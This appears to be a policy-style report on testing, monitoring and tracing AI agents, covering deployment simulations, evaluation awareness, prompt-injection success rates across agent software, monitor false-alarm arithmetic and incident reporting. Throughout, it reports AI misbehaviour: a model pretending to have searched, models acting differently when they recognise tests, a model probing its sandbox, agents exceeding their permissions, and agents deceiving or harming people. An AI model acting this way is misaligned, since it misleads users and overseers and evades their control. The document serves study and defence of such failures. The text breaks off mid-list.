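The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which ChatGPT uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that model's release and concluded that the audit would have found the problem before release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

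The error could have occurred because users asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked its predecessor, or because the simulation imitated the live product badly. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so a large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They then isolated the effect of what users had asked by comparing this replay with the one based on older conversations.

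The largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect imitation of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected. Tools also make imitation harder, because a web search returns different results from one week to the next. A test with the right requests can therefore still give a badly wrong rate if its software or tool results differ from those in the live product.

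Forecasts can also stay roughly accurate despite fairly large changes in what users ask for. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Changes in requests may still matter, because misbehaviour rates varied even while a single model was in use. This variation was typically larger than the change from one model to the next, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of it.

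All the forecasts were for ChatGPT conversations with models released within months of each other, so they do not test a new kind of environment. Williams and colleagues left out traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, where agents do much of their work. They also left out employees' conversations, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They warn that the results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", such as powerful new tools.

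Tests can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If a single occurrence were enough to reveal a problem, the rule of three would rule out anything more common than one reply in 233,000. But they assumed that their audit needed ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which raised the limit to about one reply in 35,000.

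### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of the files, websites and services at that moment. If the new model makes a different call from the old one, there is no record of what the tool would have returned. Letting an unreleased model use live systems would avoid this but could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, as in the hacking tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet in 2026.

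Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4. To make the invented responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
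- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A third model then tried to pick out the real work from pairs of real and simulated work. It mistook the simulation for the real work 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, while guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

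This is promising for coding, but it depends on records that many other settings lack. The experiment covered only tasks for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. The record of the original task helps less if the new model takes a very different approach. GPT-5.4 both invented the responses and judged realism, so it may have missed flaws that another judge would notice.

A purchasing agent's work would be harder to simulate. Its company could keep an old copy of the catalogue, but if the new model offered a supplier a lower price than the old one did, the simulator would have to guess the supplier's reply. The same problem arises whenever an agent deals with other agents, so replays are least reliable for the interactions between agents that some people see as the main danger.

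### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make results misleading even when the tests cover every setting in which the model will be used. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases it takes to be real and 0.1% of cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in 0.19% of them. In real use, where it seldom suspects a test, the rate will be close to 1%, about five times as high. Running more tests would make the 0.19% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

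Models can recognise most ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many tests were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

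A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every transcript from one set of programming tests as a test, but its written reasoning during those tests never mentioned an evaluation of its alignment. In a group of tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions), it mentioned such an evaluation in 26.8% of its answers. Most of those mentions came from a single test about sabotage, and several of the other tests had none.

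Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness directly and found that the effect on safety varied in size and direction.

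If a model can recognise a test, the results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and it is not obvious in advance which. A model that suspects a test may behave better to get a good result, or it may act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. The models in Anthropic's hacking tests seem to have done the second.

A model's written reasoning may also not reveal some of its awareness of being tested. The same review cites Deckenbach and colleagues, whose results suggest that a model can behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, without ever mentioning a test. Researchers can instead change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that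 it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Most companies that use agents cannot do this because they lack access to the model's internals.

The same paper cites an Anthropic report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. That was sensible if the evaluator couldn't tell how the model would otherwise have behaved. Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem because its prompts come from real users, but it can't replace tests of dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary use.

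### The "evaluation gap"

Performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report calls this the "evaluation gap" and attributes it to three limitations of current tests.

Many tests don't measure what they are meant to. A model may find a shortcut to the right answer in a multiple-choice test, or score lower than it could. Models with similar scores can also behave differently in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable models. People also use AI in so many ways that no set of tests can anticipate every failure.

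The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and much of it concerns chatbots. OpenAI's later results suggest that a developer with enough records can narrow the gap for common failures in familiar use. Those results do much less to address the third limitation, which matters most for agents spreading into new kinds of work.

Research on testing agents has also paid little attention to changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on the subject by their main concern, placing 105 under agents' behaviour and only 14 under whether evidence remains valid as agents and their surroundings change. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers. The review also describes an "environment mismatch" in which ordinary software testing assumes stable conditions, while agents depend on outside services, changing data and people's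 responses.

### One model in different agent software

The most direct test of whether safety carries over is to keep the model the same and change what surrounds it. Lia and Dipta did this by adding hazards to simulated apps. Several other studies from 2026 changed the agent software, the program that gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three such programs: OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Each of its 128 cases combined a harmless task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent would read, such as a setup guide, an email or a stored note. Each case ran three times in a sandbox. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the four models tested in all three programs.

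| Model | Nanobot | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 65.6% | 80.9% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw, where it ranked third. A company that chose it based on the Nanobot results and then ran it in OpenClaw would have badly underestimated how often attacks would succeed.

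Kimi K2.6 was the least safe model in every program. Average failure rates ranged from 24% to 67% across the four models and from 33% to 55% across the three programs, so the choice of model mattered more overall. Testing a model in one program therefore gives some indication of its safety in another, but does not reliably predict its exact failure rate.

Noticing an attack did not always prevent it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific security risk in 92% of its runs, yet the attack succeeded in 55%. A test of threat recognition alone would have made GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw look safe. Every case contained an attack, so the study can't show how often agents would fail in ordinary work.

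The effect can be much smaller. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. The models answered directly and through three kinds of agent software, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two kinds of software changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which split each question into parts and combined the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. It usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed on the parts.

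Even there, results for individual models differed widely from the average. On the same questions about flattery, that software lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also found that switching from multiple-choice to open questions changed the same model's scores by about 5 to 20 points. Some apparent differences between environments in other studies may likewise come from how researchers score the answers.

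The two studies probably differ because Gringras's software mostly changed how questions were presented, while the programs that Bai and colleagues compared also determined which files, tools and stored information an agent could use. If so, test results should carry over better to software that changes how a task is presented than to software that changes what an agent can do.

Better models may also stay safe more reliably when they are used in new settings. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, made 50 harmful requests to four GPT models, both on their own and in five scientific research programs. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the direct requests on its own, but with at least 20% in three of the programs. The compliance rate of GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, changed by at most two percentage points in any program, though the model was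 less consistent when the researchers tried to trick it.

Two tests of agents at work also found patterns that held across the programs the agents ran in. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, weaker models often caused harm whichever program they ran in. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested office agents in simulated workspaces. In different programs, giving an agent extra guides to its tools made unsafe actions more common, and adding a general set of instructions counteracted this. Rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7% to 23% across models, and the most capable model tied for the highest rate, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer in a new setting.

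### When past use can stand in for future use

Past use is most informative when a developer replaces the model but keeps the product, tools and kinds of user. OpenAI's forecasts were usually close in these conditions, at least for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Even then, the test has to imitate the product closely, and the grader has to detect the failure.

Measured failure rates can also predict how often an agent will fail in a new mix of familiar settings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in 10,000 catalogue orders and one in 100 marketplace orders fail. If marketplace orders grow from 1% to 10% of a company's total, it can expect its overall failure rate to rise from about 0.02% to 0.11%. The company can predict this without new tests, as long as the orders within each setting stay much the same. Defenders of wide use have a strong argument here, because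 each order adds to a record that applies to the next one.

This method doesn't work in a new kind of environment because the company has no failure rate to put into the calculation. If the purchasing agent begins to negotiate with suppliers' sales agents, even a large number of past catalogue orders can't show how often it will accept a bad contract. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures have the same weakness, since they are based on the assumption that test questions and real ones are of the same kinds.

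An agent's environment can also change without anyone moving the agent. A supplier may replace its human staff with an agent, or the company using the agent may add a payment tool. A more capable model can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for a way out of a sandbox that had contained earlier models.

Most changes to an agent's setting make it only partly new, so companies need a way to judge how far old test results apply. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* lists three features of an environment that matter for loss of control: how critical the systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. These features are useful here too, and an increase in any of them is a good reason to test again. An agent given a new catalogue with the same kind of products and spending limit would need much less testing than one given a new power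 to sign contracts.

Deployers can compare a test environment with their own setting only if the original testers described it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the tasks, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the results to real risk. With that information, a hospital could see that an agent's clean record came from coding tasks in a sandbox, and give it little weight for work with patients.

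In a completely new setting, an agent's first real uses are part of the test. A company can limit the damage by starting with only a few uses, but it then learns slowly. Suppose it sends 0.1% of its 3,000 daily orders to a new kind of seller. At most three orders a day can go wrong there, but the company will need 100 days to collect 300 orders and, if none fail, lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1%. If 2,000 companies did the same with the same agent, they would collect 6,000 orders in a day. If none of those failed, the upper bound would fall to 0.05%, provided that the companies' sellers were alike and somebody could see all the results.

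## Who can see what agents are doing

Companies can learn from one another's experience with an agent only if somebody can see the combined results. Usually nobody can, because each party involved sees a different part of the agent's work.

### Five partial views

Suppose the purchasing company's agent orders 4,000 unwanted chairs. The table shows what each party would normally know.

| Party | Can see | Can't see |
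|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text the model received and wrote, and the customer's account | Whether the order went through |
| Maker of the purchasing product | The product's design, and any records customers send back | Most of the company's own systems |
| Deployer (the purchasing company) | The employee's request, its own logs and the invoice | How the model works inside, and what outside tools did |
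| Supplier | The order and the connection it came through | The conversation behind the order, and often that an agent placed it |
| Regulator | Documents and reports that companies provide | Almost anything while it is happening |

The model provider has the broadest view, because thousands of companies may use its models. When Anthropic analyses a tool call made through its API, it can see the conversation up to that point. But it has "no reliable way" to link separate requests into sessions, so it can't follow how a customer's agent combines its actions over time. Suppose an agent has one helper read a customer list, a second compress a file and a third upload it to an outside address. Each helper's requests look like ordinary office work, so the provider would have to see them together to suspect theft.

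Claude Code is an exception because Anthropic makes the product itself. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people.

A company that makes both the model and the agent sees the most. Staufer and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI controls the model and the software around it and can see the setting in which the agent works. HubSpot, a business software company, sees less. Its customers set up their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model.

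The deployer should know its own agent best, but how much it can see depends on the product it bought. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and 6 show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit.

Even good records of what agents do can have gaps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that tools may operate outside the part of a system that the deployer monitors. An agent may also start helper agents or pass on tasks without its operator seeing.

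A website owner sees requests arrive but may not know that an agent sent them. *FP-Agent* (2026) cites a figure that bots of all kinds made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, so a request isn't suspicious just because it is automated. Some browsing agents run in a data centre, while others run in the user's own browser, so their requests come from the same computer as the user's.

Only seven of the 30 products in the index publish a stable name and set of network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

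Regulators have the least information about what agents are doing at any moment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act relies on occasional checks, which suit a fixed product better than an agent whose behaviour changes with its surroundings. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts, and an agent that makes purchases for an office would probably not count. National authorities and the EU's AI Office split enforcement, which can make it unclear who should act.

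The attack on Hugging Face shows how these gaps can delay a response. Hugging Face had records of the attack, and OpenAI had records of the agents that carried it out, but Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic which company to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that human attackers cause the same difficulty. Investigators can usually trace a single attacker through platform records, payments and court orders, but each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

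### Agents that no provider sees

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the company that trained it receives no record of what the model does and may not know that the copy exists.

This gap in visibility appears when the model itself runs on private hardware, not whenever its weights are open. Many people use open models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which link each request to an account much as Anthropic or OpenAI does. An agent program on a home computer may also send its requests to a hosted model, which leaves a record with the host.

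An agent's actions can leave traces with other parties, such as a supplier that receives its orders or a bank that sees its payments. But if the owner keeps no logs, nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted. A company has security staff who might notice a problem, while a person running an agent at home probably has nobody to do this.

It isn't clear how many agents run on models that people host themselves, though a few of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed used open-weight models. Chocron and colleagues argue that the most capable agents mostly rely on hosted models, because those are stronger and easier to use. This is a good reason to start with the hosting companies, but it will weaken if the models people can run themselves catch up.

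### One real alert in a thousand

Even a party that saw every action would struggle to pick out the harmful ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one action in a million is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Most people would consider this monitor very good, but it would flag about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one it caught.

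IDC forecasts that AI agents will take 217 billion actions a day by 2029. If one in a million were harmful, there would be 217,000 harmful actions a day. A monitor that caught 99% of these would stillmiss about 2,200. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, it would raise about 217 million false alarms a day, and only about one alert in a thousand would be real. If each alert took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 450,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

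In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Raising r from 99% to 100% would barely change the result. The false-alarm rate, f, matters far more. It would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for half of the alerts to be real.

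Dividing the work between companies makes it manageable but doesn't change the share of alerts that are false. The purchasing company, with 60,000 tool calls a day, would get about 60 false alarms a day and one real alert every 17 days. One employee could check that many alerts, but might stop reading them closely after dismissing a thousand false ones for each real one.

Companies could add a second monitor that checks only what the first one flags. If it were as good as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would reduce the 217 million alerts to about 430,000, half of them real. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Different models often make the same errors, so the second monitor may well flag the same harmless actions as the first.

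Ignoring actions that can do little damage also helps. If the original monitor watched only the 0.8% of actions that appear irreversible, and all the harmful actions were among them, about one alert in nine would be real. The second assumption is generous, because a reversible action can hurt someone before anyone reverses it. Still, the calculation strongly supports monitoring payments and deletions more closely than catalogue searches.

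### Why variety makes monitoring harder

An action that is normal in one setting may be suspicious in another, which raises the false-alarm rate of any rule that applies to both. Suppose a monitor flags every session in which an agent reads stored passwords. In ordinary office work, one in 10,000 harmless sessions does this, but in IT administration half of harmless sessions do. If 1% of sessions are IT administration, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, about 50 times the rate for office work alone. About 98% of the false alarms would come from agents doing legitimate IT work.

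Turning the rule off would stop these alarms, but the monitor would then miss an office agent stealing passwords. Separate rules for each setting would work better, but whoever runs the monitor would need to know which setting an agent is in and what is normal there, and a model provider often knows neither.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it had Claude score the risk of its customers' tool calls from 1 to 10. In its published examples, the group of calls with the highest average score (6.0) planted hidden code to steal access keys, which may have been a security test. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, although this could be a hospital agent's main job. The same call would be alarming from the purchasing agent.

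Agents are hardest to monitor in new settings because nobody yet knows what is normal there. To be reasonably sure that a monitoring rule wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless actions, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 of them without a false alarm, by the statistical rule of three. The purchasing company's agent makes that many tool calls in under half an hour, but a legal agent that reviews two contracts a week, with twenty tool calls for each, would take almost a year and a half.

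Deployers are better placed to monitor their own agents, particularly in constrained environments where few actions are normal. But a deployer can't see that the same fault has appeared at 500 other companies. Model providers and makers of widely used products can more easily spot correlated failures, even though they know less about each deployment.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders who can't watch agents at work have to rely on what developers publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of the 30 products they studied. They found nothing for 17% of the items overall, but for 56% of those about safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240).

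Developers of 25 products disclosed no results from their own safety tests. For 23 products, Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four products had a system card (a developer's report on a system's safety) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the same model can fail far more often in one piece of agent software than in another.

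Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight safety topics, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Companies that buy these agents may get more information privately, but regulators and people affected by the agents usually don't.

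A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its product, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, mainly in English and Mandarin, and ran no tests of their own. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four sent substantive comments. The index describes products as of the end of 2025, so some developers may have published more since. It also excludes agents used only inside AI companies.

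### Agents that companies didn't know they had

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies lose track of their own agents. The sponsors of the surveys below are all security or data-management companies that sell products for such problems.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Of these, 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident in their ability to see their agents. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripts. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, so an agent may keep its passwords and permissions after people stop using it.

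Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", based on respondents who said they had found agents they hadn't known about. The other 18% are not necessarily better informed, because companies that search carefully will find more agents than companies that never look.

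The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published five days earlier, describes another survey, commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for agents. It found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations and that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In Token's survey, 65% reported an agent-related incident. The difference may come from the wording or the choice of respondents, and it is large enough that neither percentage is a reliable estimate for companies in general.

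The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, and the report is dated August 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*). Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies, but only 29% reported a measurable effect (Infosecurity Magazine, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

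About 47% of respondents to Cequence's survey lacked a reliable list of their agents. Only seven organisations said they most often learned of their agents' behaviour first from a customer or partner. This may be because companies usually notice it first, or because outsiders don't know whom to tell.

There is also some evidence that companies know less than they did about their employees' AI use. SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* covers a survey by AvePoint, which sells data-governance software. The share of respondents who couldn't tell whether employees were using generative AI tools without approval rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. For agent tools, the 2026 figure was 21.1%. Part of the rise could come from a change in who answered, or from companies realising how little they knew.

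In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, only 23% said they had full visibility into their agents, according to MSSP Alert's *Enterprise AI agent adoption outpaces security controls, report finds*. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* adds that 88% of respondents could not undo agents' actions without disrupting their systems. Rubrik sells data-recovery software, so it has a commercial interest in this second finding.

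The survey sponsors all benefit if companies worry about agents, so their exact percentages deserve little weight. Their broad conclusion is more credible, because respondents had little reason to invent gaps in their own work. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) also reports that the practitioners interviewed agreed almost unanimously that companies first need a list of their agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active.

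### Identifiers

An identifier is a name or code that shows which agent took an action. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each instance its own lasting identifier so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. To do this, the purchasing company would need 3,000 new identifiers a day.

Adoption of agent identification is uneven. In Cequence's survey, 54.5% of companies required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% required one but didn't enforce it consistently. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its requests to websites. OpenAI publishes a key that websites can use to check that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't show whether the user wanted a purchase the agent is making.

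Common standards for agent identity are still some way off. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should expire with the task, and how organisations should issue and cancel the keys that prove it. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that a project to demonstrate the technology is still at the planning stage.

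Knowing which agent acted also doesn't settle who is responsible for that agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes linking each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. It also describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal to register agents in tiers, much as companies are registered.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. If an unknown agent keeps sending a shop abusive messages, an authorised body, such as the messaging platform's abuse team, would put an unusual code like "RMA-7T4Q19" in a reply. When the agent reads the reply, the code goes to its model provider as part of the next request. The provider can then search its logs from around that time for the code and find the account the agent is using.

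In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, this method identified the right session almost every time. However, it works only while the agent is still reading messages, and only if the model's host keeps logs and agrees to search them. Investigators may have to ask several hosts, and they will find nothing if the model runs on a private machine.

### Registries

A registry lists agents along with their owners and permissions. The six cybersecurity agencies advise each organisation to keep one, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. An unlisted purchasing agent, for example, would be unable to open the budget system. This check can't stop an agent that works through an employee's own account, because the system identifies the agent as the employee.

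Software can help find agents that nobody registered. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a free detector for Windows computers that can find even a short script that calls a model, which would not appear on any list of AI products. It combines weak signs from records the computer already keeps, such as running programs and network connections. A connection to a model provider may come from an approved program, and an unfamiliar script may have nothing to do with AI, but the two together are stronger evidence of an unregistered agent. The detector can't find agents on machines where the company hasn't installed it, such as employees' personal phones.

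The EU AI Act requires providers of many high-risk systems to register them in an EU database before release. Providers must also register systems that are used in high-risk areas but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The database could show a regulator that a product exists, but not how many deployments it has or what they do. Most ordinary office agents would not be in it.

### Logs

Logs are the most basic remedy, since investigators can't reconstruct an event that nobody recorded. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, the messages between agents and the intermediate results, and note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this. In Cequence's survey, just over 46% of companies could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

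An agent's own log also depends on what the agent reports. *AgentSpy* (2026) avoids this by recording activity from the computer's operating system, including every program started, file opened and outside address contacted. If the purchasing agent runs a script that copies the customer list, the record shows the copying whether or not the agent mentions it. The record covers only that computer, so it can show that the agent contacted a supplier but not what the supplier's system did next.

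*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers, benchmarks and other documents about agents, of which 37 clearly included monitoring or records of actions. Even a complete record of actions may not show who authorised a tool call or whether anyone independently checked the result. If the record shows only that an agent ordered 4,000 chairs, the company can't tell whether to correct the agent or a manager who approved the order.

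*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events and deployers to keep the logs they control, but doesn't define a format for recording an agent's session. Two companies whose agents interact could both comply and still be unable to match their records.

More logging also adds to the volume of records to search. The cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find anything useful.

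### Watching tools and patterns of use

Monitoring which tools people install can give early warning of what agents will be able to do, as Stein's data did for payments. Within a company, the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and readable records of how agents use them. A list of tools doesn't show whether a particular payment was right.

Model providers can also study how their models are used without reading customers' conversations. In Anthropic's method, Claude sorts the data into groups, and staff see only the combined results. Anthropic found this way that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

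The method also drops any group with too few customers or tool calls. If only three hospitals let an agent order medicines, that use might never appear in the results. This is a serious weakness if a few deployments create most of the risk. Providers could look at individual accounts instead, as they would have to when tracing a harmful agent, but their customers would lose some privacy.

### The cybersecurity agencies' advice

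The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend giving each agent its own hard-to-forge cryptographic identity and using several independent monitors that check one another.

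To protect evidence of what agents have done, the agencies also recommend preventing agents from altering their own logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. They want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

One of their examples closely resembles the purchasing agent. A company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Better logging alone would not fix this, but narrower permissions would limit the damage.

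The guidance is voluntary, and there seems to be no public count of who follows it. Cequence's survey suggests that many companies don't follow one of the guidance's central points, which is to give agents only the access they need. Just 32.7% did so, though 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary.

The agencies also warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. In the same survey, 32.2% of companies could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. If the purchasing agent places 3,000 orders in an eight-hour day, it would place more than 1,100 during a three-hour delay.

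## Whether failures are found and counted

If the purchasing company quietly returns its 4,000 unwanted chairs, nobody else learns of its agent's mistake. Wide use can make agents safer only if news of a failure reaches people who can fix the same fault elsewhere. Several organisations now publish counts of AI failures, and some of these rose steeply in 2026. How well the counts reflect failure rates depends on how failures come to be included.

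### From a failure to a record

Before a failure enters a public record, somebody has to notice it, recognise that an AI system caused it, and report it. A database or authority then has to accept the report.

In early 2026, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. This failure was easy to notice because the post attacked Shambaugh himself, and he described the incident on his own blog.

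Most failures are harder to notice. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok misled a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. If a purchasing agent regularly paid 4% too much, the invoices would look normal.

Monitoring software doesn't find everything either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. Monitors may have reported an even smaller share of all incidents, because the study could include only those that people or monitors had found.

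It can also be hard to recognise that an agent caused a failure, especially for people who didn't choose to use one. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that an Australian gym member's agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place, without the user's knowledge. The removed member had no obvious reason to suspect an agent.

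Many people who recognise a failure never report it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality stops many professionals from sharing what happened, and that less technical users may not realise a failure is worth reporting.

The effect differs between settings. The table uses invented figures for two of them.

| | Software developers | Insurance office |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | 80% | 40% |
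| They recognise AI as the cause | 90% | 50% |
| They report it publicly | 5% | 1% |
| A database accepts the report | 50% | 50% |
| Records per 10,000 failures | 180 | 10 |

With 10,000 failures in each setting, the database would hold 180 coding cases and 10 insurance cases, and coding would look 18 times as dangerous as insurance work. If half of the coding failures happened in insurance offices instead, the total number of records would drop from 190 to 105, even though agents failed just as often. A public count can therefore fall just because agents have spread to places where people report a smaller share of failures.

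### How 698 incidents came out of 3.4 million posts

*Scheming in the wild*, published in April 2026 by the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), looks for failures that never reach the news. It counts cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

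Shaffer Shane and colleagues selected their cases in four steps:

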